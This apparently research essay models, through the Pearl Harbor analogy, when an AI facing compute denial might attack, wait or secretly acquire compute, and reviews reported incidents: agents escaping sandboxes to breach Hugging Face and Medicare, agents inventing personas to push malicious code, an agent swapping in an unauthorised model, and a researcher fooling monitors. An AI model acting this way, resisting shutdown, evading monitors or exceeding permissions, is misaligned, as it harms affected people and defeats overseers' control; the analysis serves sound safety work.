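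Japan's chances were falling, so better information about its oil would not have given Tokyo a reason to wait. Knowing when its time will run out matters most to a party that is getting stronger in the meantime, which is a more plausible position for an AI than it was for Japan.

A hidden copy changes the timing again. If the copy from the earlier example, worth 0.25, would survive a cutoff but not the search after a failed attack, losing its running instances harms the AI less. With an average wait of 30 days, the AI should then delay its attack until day 35, when q is 0.55, but it has only a 31 percent chance of lasting that long. The copy therefore makes an attack less likely, but more dangerous if it comes.

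*Can the AI afford to wait?* describes a similar trade-off without the numbers, and notes that an AI could be mistaken about how fast training would change its goals. The paper also suggests estimating how often companies abandon AI projects for unrelated reasons. An AI could do little about that risk, so the risk would set a minimum level of urgency.

### When the AI does not know the risk

The calculation above assumes that the AI knows its daily risk of being cut off. If it doesn't, it can learn about that risk from each day that passes without a cutoff. Suppose it thinks people are equally likely to be hunting for it, with an average of 10 days until a cutoff, or barely looking, with an average of 100 days. It would then estimate its risk on the first day at about 5.5 percent. If that risk stayed constant, the AI should attack immediately.

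But a hunted AI would survive for 10 days only 37 percent of the time, while one that people were barely looking for would survive 90 percent of the time. After surviving 10 days, the AI should raise its estimate that it is fairly safe from 50 to 71 percent, and after 30 days to 94 percent. At that point it should keep waiting, even though q has already reached 0.50. On the first day, a plan to wait until day 60 is worth about 0.22, slightly more than the 0.20 from attacking at once. So it may be better for an AI that doesn't know its risk to wait, even when an AI with a known, constant risk of the same size should not.

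The inference can fail badly because it assumes that the people hunting for the AI are equally likely to strike on any day. Careful investigators might instead spend a month finding every running copy and then shut them all down at once. The AI would see 30 quiet days and conclude that it was safe just as the danger was greatest. That would suit the investigators, since an AI that thinks it is safe has no reason to rush.

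### Preparing a cutoff in secret

Roosevelt publicly froze Japan's assets, so Tokyo knew straight away that its oil supply was in danger, though it took some weeks to learn that the freeze meant no oil at all. A data centre's operators can plan a shutdown without telling the AI, if they keep the plan out of email, chat and documents that it can read. The Claude model in Anthropic's blackmail test learned of its shutdown from the fictional company's messages.

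An AI that doesn't expect a cutoff won't attack to prevent one. If the cutoff reaches every running copy, complete secrecy removes the danger of a preemptive attack like Japan's in 1941 and makes denial more effective. But any copy it misses will suddenly discover that it is cornered, and the humans will have lost their chance to talk to it first.

Secrecy also works less well as a general policy than as a one-time measure. If developers always shut down suspect systems without warning, other AIs could learn this from news reports or their training data. They would then face the constant risk in the table, and some would do best to attack early. Announcing every shutdown a month ahead would be worse if the AI was getting stronger, because it would have a fixed date to prepare for.

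Developers could publicly promise to store the weights of any system they shut down and to review the decision later, while keeping the shutdown date secret. This would make submission more attractive to the AI without telling it how long it had to prepare an attack.

### How well models judge their own chances

An AI that knew how long its resources would last would still have to estimate its chance of success, and current models do this badly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict, before trying each of 1,140 short programming tasks, whether they could solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally more accurate, but the Claude models became steadily less overconfident as they became more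 capable.

The same researchers then gave models a reason to be careful. Each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned a dollar for each accepted job it completed and lost a dollar for each one it failed. They chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It became more cautious but hardly any better at telling which jobs it could do.

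The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. A cornered AI of this kind might reason just as the S × q model supposes and still attack when it should not. Suppose it believes its chance of success is 0.40 and rising by 0.01 a day, when the true chance is 0.20 and rising at the same rate. With an average wait of 30 days, it should wait until day 10, when the true chance reaches the 0.30 limit. But its estimate is already above that limit, so it attacks immediately.

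Models do not reliably become less overconfident as they work. Barkan and colleagues also asked models for a new estimate after every step of longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, including on tasks they went on to fail, and models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports overconfidence even after agents had finished their work. In the largest gap, Gemini predicted success 77 percent of the time and succeeded 22 percent of the time. Adversarial prompting reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

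Overconfidence makes an attack more likely but a successful attack less likely. The measurements come from programming tasks, though, and nobody knows whether a model would be as optimistic about defeating its developers. Many models in the job experiment were also risk-averse and turned down work they expected to be slightly profitable, which would offset some of the optimism. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly.

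### Models that run short of time or credit

A model can know its deadline and still lose track of the time left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes, deducting time for each message according to its length. Two copies of a GPT-5.1 model reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when told the limit only at the start, and in 97 of 300 when each message came with the number of seconds left. Their offers were about equally good in both versions, but they were much more likely to accept one when shown the time left.

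The same model reached a deal about 99 percent of the time when the limit was a number of turns, so it could negotiate well enough. But poor timekeeping is only part of the explanation. Sehgal and colleagues found that a vague cue that time was short could work better than an exact countdown, and that telling models to track the time themselves helped some and hurt others.

A rogue AI could check a computer's clock, but these models had no clock. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI could find out the time, and more about whether it would act on that information. Contrary to the worked example, an AI that knew its deadline might let it pass unless something kept reminding it how little time was left.

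In another case, a model discovered that a resource was short only after it had run out. Wiblin describes a test from METR's study of agents in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account it had been given, but the account had no credits left. Opus 4.6 noted that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scorer would check only the output. It searched the internet for a free AI model and used that instead.

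This is a very small example of losing access to compute. The model had no reserve of compute to plan around. It found a substitute, as Japan tried to do in the Indies, and broke its instructions in the process, but it did not attack or give up. It was apparently trying to finish the task, so the case is not evidence about self-preservation. Wiblin nevertheless thinks compute limits are the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start running copies of itself without permission, because developers routinely impose those limits and train models to finish tasks by almost any means.

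If he is right, being denied resources could lead an AI to break rules well before it thinks about survival. Developers could reduce the temptation quite easily by giving models an approved way to report that they have run out and ask for more. If a model used it, developers would also learn what it was short of, which a secret substitute would hide.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

The closest experiment to a cornered power with a known deadline is a set of war games between language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a list of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models didn't see: 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening a strategic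 nuclear strike, and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

Nine of the games had no stated deadline and 12 did. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

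Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline, which weakens this as evidence that deadlines provoke attacks. GPT-5.2's open-ended games were about matters such as an alliance's credibility or a shift in power, while those with deadlines included a fight for a regime's survival and a fear of a first strike. The higher stakes might explain part of the change. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two, though he thinks the pattern across scenarios points to the deadline. Claude reached about the same level of escalation either way, so the large effect comes mainly from one model.

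Three players reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 twice picked a lesser action, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. The games show how a desperate player that intends to stop short of all-out war can still cause it.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, however badly it was losing. But every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a concession could do little for a player already behind. Japan's leaders thought in 1941 that concessions would do little for them, too. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models would rather fight than submit. A game that rewarded the loser for settling would be a better test of whether they can submit.

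The timing of the endings only partly fits the worked example. Six of the 12 deadline games finished within two turns of the deadline, as expected if players waited for their last chance, but the other six ended well before it. Payne concludes from GPT-5.2's reversal that developers should test a model's safety under different time pressures. A model that behaves mildly with no deadline may not do so when it has one.

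The players in Payne's games knew every deadline, so the games cannot show how models behave when the end could come at any time. Researchers could test this by running one crisis in three versions, with a fixed final turn, with a constant chance of ending after each turn, and with an ending that the players do not expect. If players act as the arithmetic predicts, one whose position was improving would strike late when the end was fixed, earlier when it was random, and often not at all when it was unexpected.

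## Speed of decision and the time left for warning

A deadline puts the most pressure on a party that needs a long time to prepare. Japan took 134 days to go from the freeze to the first bombs, and it could have turned back until almost the end. An AI might prepare and attack in days or hours, which would leave people less time to notice its plans or make it an offer, but would also give the AI less reason to commit early.

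Speed here means the time a party takes to decide on an attack, to prepare it and to carry it out. Japan decided and prepared slowly, then struck quickly. An AI might decide far faster than Japan did and still need a long time to prepare.

### How Japan used its 134 days

Japan's leaders did not finish deciding until 1 December, six days before the attack. They held 56 Liaison Conferences from April to December, roughly one every four or five days, and moved the deadline for the talks with America three times, from early October to 29 November.

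Japan had a deadline because its oil stocks were shrinking, but the military timetable did more to determine the date. Morton writes that the army needed five months to conquer Malaya and wanted to finish by spring, the best season for fighting in Manchuria if the Soviet Union attacked. December and January also offered a favourable moon and tide for landings. The planners thought American reinforcements would make the plan extremely risky, if not impossible, by March 1942.

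Japan began preparing long before the decision. The army started tropical training in December 1940, and by January 1941 Japanese pilots were photographing the coast of Malaya and the Philippines. Soon after the conference of 6 September, General Sugiyama ordered detailed plans for each target. The attack came three months after the conference.

The order for the attack went out on 20 November but told commanders to wait for the result of the talks. The carriers sailed on 26 November and spent 11 days at sea. On 2 December the navy's chief of staff gave the commanders the date of the attack, but they still had orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. Japan prepared and even sailed before the final vote, which kept its choice open and let it attack only six days after voting.

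### Why the delay did not prevent surprise

The slow build-up gave Washington plenty of evidence. Roosevelt used MAGIC to follow Tokyo's argument that summer over whether to attack north or south, which he called "a real drag-down and knock-out fight". Ambassador Grew reported talk in Tokyo of a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor as early as 27 January, and on 3 November he warned that war might come with "dramatic and dangerous suddenness". American observers also saw Japanese ships moving towards Malaya and gathering at Formosa (now Taiwan), the staging area for the attack on the Philippines.

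Washington did pass warnings on. On 24 November the navy told its Pacific commanders that Japan might make a surprise move in any direction. On the 27th it sent what it called a war warning, which named the Philippines, Borneo and the Kra Peninsula north of Malaya as likely targets. Neither message mentioned Pearl Harbor. By 6 December the Philippines were on full air alert, with troops in position along the beaches.

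The evidence pointed south because most of the Japanese forces were going south. The carriers had assembled out of sight in the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Until the final months of 1941, according to Record, many in the Roosevelt administration shared Acheson's certainty that no rational Japanese would want war with America. Those who did had little reason to take Grew's January report seriously.

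The last warning to Hawaii arrived too late. On the morning of 7 December, codebreakers had a message telling the Japanese ambassador to deliver his government's final note at 1 p.m. in Washington, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, thought the hour might be significant and wrote a new alert. He turned down the navy's offer of its radio. After a series of delays, the army sent the alert by commercial telegraph, and a bicycle messenger was still carrying it when the attack began.

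With a few more hours, that message might have arrived in time. Even weeks of extra time would probably have made little difference beyond that, because Washington already knew that war was close but had no reason to look for carriers north of Hawaii.

### Why speed could make an AI more dangerous

Japan decided slowly, which gave people chances to prevent the war, such as Konoye's six-week reprieve and the draft temporary agreement, even if they wasted them. An AI that decided within minutes and attacked within hours would leave no time for such efforts. It might also attack before discovering a mistake, such as taking routine maintenance for the start of a permanent shutdown.

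Diplomacy struggled to keep up with events even in 1941. Roosevelt's personal appeal to the Emperor reached Tokyo at noon on 7 December, local time, but Ambassador Grew did not receive it until nine that evening. He took it to the foreign minister shortly after midnight, a few hours before the attack.

Goldstein expects AIs to make decisions on a different time scale from humans, possibly in nanoseconds. He adds that the effect on either side's chance of winning is hard to predict, which gives the two sides one more thing to disagree about. Today's language models are far slower than that, taking seconds or minutes to reason through a difficult choice, but they are still much faster than a government cabinet.

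### The last moment to commit

Slowness is also dangerous, because a slow attacker must commit to an attack before it knows whether it needs one. Suppose a party will lose its ability to act at time T and needs time P to prepare an attack. It must start preparing by T − P. If the cutoff is 100 days away, the latest start depends on P as follows.

| Time needed to prepare (P) | Latest start, in days from now | Longest warning the other side can get |
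|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10 | 90 days |
| 10 days | 90 | 10 days |
| 6 hours | 99.75 | 6 hours |

The party can keep negotiating until T − P without giving up its chance to attack. If it starts preparing then, its opponents have at most P to detect the preparations. The two periods add up to T, so an attacker that prepares faster leaves more time for talks and less for warning.

Japan was near the top of this table. It needed about three months to prepare for a December attack, so the government ordered its forces to get ready in early September, well before it could know whether Hull would offer better terms in late November. An AI that needed only six hours to prepare could wait to see the terms before starting.

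Japan started preparing before it decided to attack, and it could have stopped at any point that autumn. But preparation makes it harder to back down, as Konoye found when Tojo held him to the deadline. An AI that could put off preparing would avoid some of that pressure.

Waiting has less advantage if the AI does not know T, because uncertainty about the date leads it to attack earlier. The AI may also prepare early if it can do so with little effort and without anyone noticing. A stolen password, for example, can sit unused for months. An AI that had collected enough of them might need only hours to attack, and its opponents would have missed their chance to catch it preparing.

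Greater speed therefore makes a premature attack less likely but any attack harder to stop. People monitoring a fast AI would have to check on it at intervals shorter than P, the time it needs to prepare an attack. A weekly review of its logs would do little to stop an attack that takes six hours to prepare.

### Sudden and gradual denial

The same arithmetic shows how sudden a cutoff has to be. Let N be the time from when the AI learns of the cutoff to when its last running copy stops. The AI can get an attack ready in time if N is longer than P, but not if N is shorter.

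Japan had about two years of oil and needed only a few months to prepare its attack. An AI that needed six hours to prepare would be in a similar position if its developers announced a shutdown and took three days to complete it, because it would have 12 times as long as it needed. The developers might consider this an emergency stop even though it would be gradual relative to the AI's speed.

Research on war between states seems to favour gradual shifts in power. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift makes the declining side more likely to use force because it has less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an accommodation. Levy's examples of sudden shifts include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked Russia, and the Czech sale of arms to Egypt in 1955, the year before Israel attacked Egypt.

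In both cases the side that felt threatened still had its army. Levy's argument also applies to a sudden cutoff that leaves an AI with half its running copies. A cutoff that stops every copy within minutes leaves the AI with nothing to fight with. The most dangerous choice is a cutoff that is too fast for negotiation and too slow to prevent an attack. For an AI with a P of six hours, such a cutoff could take anywhere from half a day to a week.

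### What would slow an AI down

These examples assume that an AI that thinks fast can also act fast, which is often untrue. An AI that needed to build robots or weapons would have to wait for factories, deliveries and repairs. One that relied on human helpers would have to wait for them to answer messages, travel and sleep. If an AI's plan required either, its P might be months, and it would have to commit early for the same reason Japan did.

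An attack can also take a long time to complete even when the first strike is fast. The raid on Pearl Harbor took a morning, but Japan expected the conquest of Malaya alone to take five months. An AI might break into a power company's computers overnight and still be a long way from running a power grid without people. Its opponents would have that time to respond, but only after the attack had begun.

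Compute also limits speed. Suppose an attack takes 24,000 chip-hours to prepare and the AI can divide the work evenly among its chips. Preparation would take one day with 1,000 chips, two days with 500, and ten days with 100.

Now suppose the remaining chips will be switched off a week later. An AI with 500 chips can still finish with five days to spare, but one with 100 chips cannot. A deep first cut may therefore prevent an attack even if it leaves some copies running, while from a shallow one the AI mainly learns that more cuts are coming. If the AI expects the deep cut, it has to do the work beforehand, so a deep cut only helps people who can keep the plan secret from the AI. These figures are invented, and no one has measured the real ones.

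### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The best evidence on how fast AI agents can act together comes from July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that it was testing how well models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents were working in sealed environments without internet access, but they got out through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages.

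The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

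| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May to 26 June | Left each other notes in the package store, reached the internet and gained administrator access to the store | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May |
| 27 June to 7 July | Overloaded the store, which failed on 4 July | Responders let the test continue on 27 June, took the store offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July |
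| 8 July | Set up a new message board | |
| 10 July | Found working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them | |
| 11 July | Read files on Hugging Face's servers, then ran their own commands there | |
| 12 July | Gained control of several groups of servers | |
| 13 July | Lost their access | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI |
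| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |

#### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Nobody had threatened to shut the agents down or take away their compute, so the incident cannot show whether a cornered AI would attack, but it does give some idea of how quickly one could.

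#### How fast they moved

Early on 11 July, one of the agents found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files. By that afternoon, over 90 percent of the 533 agents then on the message board had joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Some Japanese leaders hesitated or objected in 1941, but hardly any of these agents held back, even though there were hundreds of them.

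Preparing took longer, with about 65 hours between the first message on the main board and the first command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers. People caused part of the delay. On 10 July agents asked for access to private datasets, and some got no reply. The agents also made many mistakes. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). The agents were fast largely because they could quickly replace a failed approach with another.

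Once the agents could run commands, they went from a single working process to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The times are approximate, because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct many of them and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. Even so, the sequence took days rather than months, and the agents needed no factories or human accomplices. An AI's speed advantage is clearest in tasks like taking over computers.

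#### Missed warnings

Speed does not explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack. The first attempt to break out through the package store came on 8 May, 64 days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to agents that were using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the messages' significance at the time. It now accepts that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

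The failure to understand the warning signs resembles 1941 more closely than the attack itself does, because in both cases people had weeks of evidence and misjudged what it meant. One of the investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last. But another warning might not help much if people overlook the signs for two months.

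#### What happened when agents lost access

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process killed them. The effect was like a sudden but incomplete cutoff. The attack slowed sharply, but the surviving agents carried on, and on 13 July they used a new flaw to get deeper into the package store. Nobody was in a position to recall these agents the way Japan's government could have recalled its carriers.

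When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents that day, some decided to wait for the service to recover, and one told the others that its credentials no longer worked. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how an AI would react to losing its own compute, because the agents had lost a tool and could keep running without it.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access using code and key material that earlier agents had left in the package store. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An AI that inherits such work starts with a much shorter preparation time, P, than the AI that did it.

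OpenAI then took nine days to do what anyone denying compute to a rogue AI would have to do. On 20 July it stopped the tests and cut off the agents' outbound network access. By 23 July it had reports that every job using that family of models had stopped. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model most responsible, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Agents like these could have done a lot in that time if they had been trying to stay running. Blocking the network on the first day was probably the most useful step, because it limited what any version still running could reach.

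## Hidden action in place of open war

OpenAI's agents misused its systems for more than two months before the company understood what they were doing. Japan also kept its plans secret in 1941, but the attack itself was bound to reveal them. An AI that was losing compute might be able to replace it secretly, in which case cutting off its compute would provoke no visible attack.

In a surprise attack, the attacker hides when and where it will strike, but the victim usually learns who did it as soon as the attack begins. In clandestine action, the attacker hides the act itself, so the victim does not know anything has happened. In covert action, the attacker hides its own role, so the victim may see the damage but cannot tell who caused it.

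| Kind of action | What the actor hides | Japanese example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack | Time and place | The raid on Pearl Harbor | Disabling many companies' computers at once, then making demands |
| Clandestine action | The act | A naval officer posing as a diplomat in Honolulu reported on ships in the harbour | Running a copy on rented machines that nobody is watching |
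| Covert action | The author | Army officers blew up a railway in 1931 and blamed the Chinese | Sabotage that looks like the work of a criminal gang |

The railway explosion near the Manchurian city of Mukden gave the Japanese army its pretext for seizing the region. A year later, a League of Nations commission concluded that Japan had not acted in legitimate self-defence, but by then Japan controlled Manchuria. The officers could hide who had set off the explosion, but the occupation that followed was openly Japanese.

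### Secrecy and declaration in December 1941

Japan needed secrecy until the raid on Pearl Harbor began and had little use for it afterwards. Tokyo sent its embassy in Washington a final 14-part note to deliver at 1 p.m. on 7 December, about 25 minutes before the raid began. Embassy staff were slow to decode and type the note, so Ambassador Nomura did not hand it to Secretary of State Hull until about 2:20 p.m., nearly an hour after the first bombs fell. Hull already knew its contents because American codebreakers had read it.

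The late delivery of Japan's note made the attack look more treacherous, but on-time delivery would have changed little. The note ended the talks without declaring war, and Japan's formal declaration came hours after the attack. Britain received no note, although Japanese troops landed in Malaya more than an hour before the raid on Hawaii. The embassy is usually blamed for the delay, but Takeo Iguchi, a former Japanese diplomat, later argued that officials in Tokyo had held the note back on purpose.

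Nobody had to investigate who had attacked Pearl Harbor, and Congress declared war the next day with a single vote against. Japan could not have hidden its conquest of the Dutch East Indies either, because it had to drive out the defenders, hold the oil fields and ship the oil home. The roughly 10 million barrels that reached Japan in 1942 would have taken about 100 tanker voyages at 100,000 barrels each.

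Japan needed America to know who was winning, because it hoped America would give up the fight. A hidden attacker cannot win a war that way, because nobody can make concessions to an opponent they have not identified. This makes covert action less useful to an AI that wants humans to agree to something, but not to one that only wants compute.

### What an AI could do in secret

A cornered AI would have hidden options between submission and open war, which the comparison with Japan leaves out. It could earn or steal money and rent machines under a false name. It could sabotage the tools people use to find it or the newer models they are building to replace it. It could also get people to act on its behalf, for example by inventing supporters who campaign against a shutdown.

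These options need different kinds of secrecy. Secretly obtained compute is most useful if nobody notices it, so the AI would want to hide the whole operation. Sabotage usually has visible effects, so the AI would have to make it look like an accident or someone else's work. Influence depends on people seeing the message and misjudging who sent it.

The earlier illustrative figures can show when an AI would choose secrecy. For the AI whose developers were slowly cutting off its compute, an immediate attack was worth 0.2 and submission 0.1. Suppose it tries to replace the lost compute in secret. If it succeeds, it recovers the position it had before the cutoff, worth 0.32. If investigators catch it, it has only 0.05 left. With a chance *u* of staying hidden, the attempt is worth

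0.32u + 0.05(1 − u)

This is more than 0.2 when *u* is above about 0.56. An AI with a 70 percent chance of staying hidden would get about 0.24, so it would not attack. Denial would have led it to acquire compute secretly, and the people imposing the denial would not see it doing so.

Stronger defences against open attack would not solve this problem. If they cut the value of an attack from 0.2 to 0.05, the AI would rule out war but would still prefer the secret attempt to submission whenever *u* was above about 0.19, so humans would have to catch more than four in five attempts to make it submit. The option of acting secretly therefore makes an attack less likely and denial less effective, unless detection is very good.

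### How secrecy weakens denial

In one morning, the raid on Pearl Harbor ended a long American argument about whether to enter the war. A rogue AI that acts in secret may never cause such a sudden shift. A company might find an unexplained bill, a programmer might reject suspicious code, or a bank might close an account opened with false papers, and each would treat the incident as ordinary fraud or error. A government that had resolved to shut down data centres if a rogue AI attacked might therefore never recognise an attack.

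Governments could set a lower threshold, such as any copy of a model found running without permission. But agents sometimes exceed their permissions while trying to finish ordinary tasks, so this would produce many false alarms. Officials would do a lot of damage and soon lose public support if they responded to each one with a large shutdown, but the threshold would mean little if they ignored most of them.

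Hidden action also leaves doubt about who acted, because criminals and foreign governments steal passwords, rent machines under false names and sabotage rivals too, and they may use AI to do it. Investigators who find an AI agent on a hacked machine still have to work out whether a person sent it. If they wrongly blame another country, they could start a conflict between humans while the rogue AI keeps its compute.

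Cutting off an adversary's resources may also appear to work when it has not, as the embargo may have appeared to in August 1941, when Japan was quiet. An AI's silence would be even harder to interpret, because an AI that has lost its compute may look the same from outside as one that has secretly replaced it.

Finding no sign of the AI after a cutoff is stronger evidence that the cutoff worked if the monitoring is good. Suppose investigators think there is an even chance that a cutoff stopped the AI, and that they have a 40 percent chance of finding a surviving operation within a month. If they find nothing in that month, they should raise their estimate that the cutoff worked from 50 percent to only about 63 percent. With a 90 percent chance of finding a surviving operation, they should raise it to about 91 percent. Before starting a cutoff, they should therefore test their monitoring with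 a planted copy of the AI to learn how often they would find a real surviving operation.

### Limits on hidden action

An AI could not easily hide enough compute to replace what it had lost. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, renting an eight-chip server costs about $17,000 a month. A thousand chips would cost about $2.2 million a month and draw 700 kilowatts before cooling, at 700 watts each. Someone would have to pay those bills, and if the AI stole the compute instead, the machines' owners may notice that their own work has slowed down.

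If the AI started with one server and doubled its chips every month, it would pass 1,000 chips after seven months. With a 20 percent risk of discovery each month, it would have about a 21 percent chance of getting that far, and the risk would probably rise as the operation grew. Denial can therefore limit how large a hidden AI becomes, even if it does not stop the AI.

An AI could not hide a takeover forever, because the people who ran the factories or power stations it took over would notice that they had lost control. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could rule in secret, but people might not notice in time. The truth about the Mukden incident came out only after Japan had conquered Manchuria. An AI could also influence a government through officials who thought they were following their own judgement, so that people saw the policies but not the AI's part in them.

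Discovery could corner the AI as Japan was cornered in 1941. The calculation above assumed that an AI caught in a secret attempt had only 0.05 left. If it could still launch the attack worth 0.2, the secret attempt would be worth 0.32u + 0.2(1 − u), which is never less than 0.2. The AI would therefore lose nothing by trying in secret first and attacking if investigators found it. The attack would come when they confronted it, perhaps months after the cutoff, so they might not realise that denial had led to it.

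This gives investigators another reason to keep quiet until they can stop every running copy, but if the hidden operation is already causing harm, they might not have time to find them all. The objections make a large hidden operation less likely, but they do not rule out a small one that turns violent when someone finds it.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

The real cases so far show how well AI agents can act unnoticed and how quickly people find out, but none shows an AI reacting to a campaign to deny it resources.

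METR published the broadest assessment, its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. METR assessed the potential for a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

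This study found that agents could start a small rogue deployment, but could not keep it going if the company investigated or tried hard to shut it down. METR thought the agents plausibly had the motive as well. The finding that they could not hide from an investigation applies to deployments of significant scale, so it does not rule out hiding a very small one.

METR assessed the agents' abilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about their real work. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a hidden AI would need most.

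Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions when a task was hard, sometimes egregiously. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task could still start a rogue deployment, but it might have no reason to keep it going after the task ends.

METR also tested whether monitoring would catch such behaviour. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, whereas current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. METR found that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so it thinks current models would find it very hard to disable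 or fool the monitors.

These findings favour denial, at least against the agents that METR studied. METR expects a rogue deployment to fail when the company is actively investigating, as it would be during a denial campaign. The findings are less reassuring about a deployment that nobody suspects. METR also warned that more robust deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, so its judgement may already be out of date.

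### Covert action in AISI's tests

Agents that AISI tested in July 2026 took covert action against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried, over 122 runs, to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The agents could access the open internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities.

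In 10 of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent events. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It proposed the change publicly, but invented several people to hide who was behind it and used them to press a real maintainer to approve it, which the maintainer refused to do. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them to run its code.

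When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It hid better instead of escalating to open attack, which is a small piece of evidence about what an AI does when people begin to discover it. But the agent had not lost any compute, and nobody had yet threatened to stop it.

Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Stopping an agent therefore does not necessarily undo its hidden work.

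The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of the 28th. Within an hour of the alert, the team ended every run and isolated the machines. It found no resulting harm outside the laboratory. But AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it says only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes in several cases.

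AISI warns against generalising from so few events in such unusual conditions. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task without exceeding its limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this error. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents understood they were dealing with real people. Even if they thought it was all fiction, they treated false identities as a way to reach a goal, and an AI trying to replace lost compute could do the same.

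### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and the government did not learn of it for almost three months. The agent was an experimental model for internal use, running without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions.

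Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
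| 11 September | The agency's security staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of past training and test runs. It then took about four weeks to send an email, which went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

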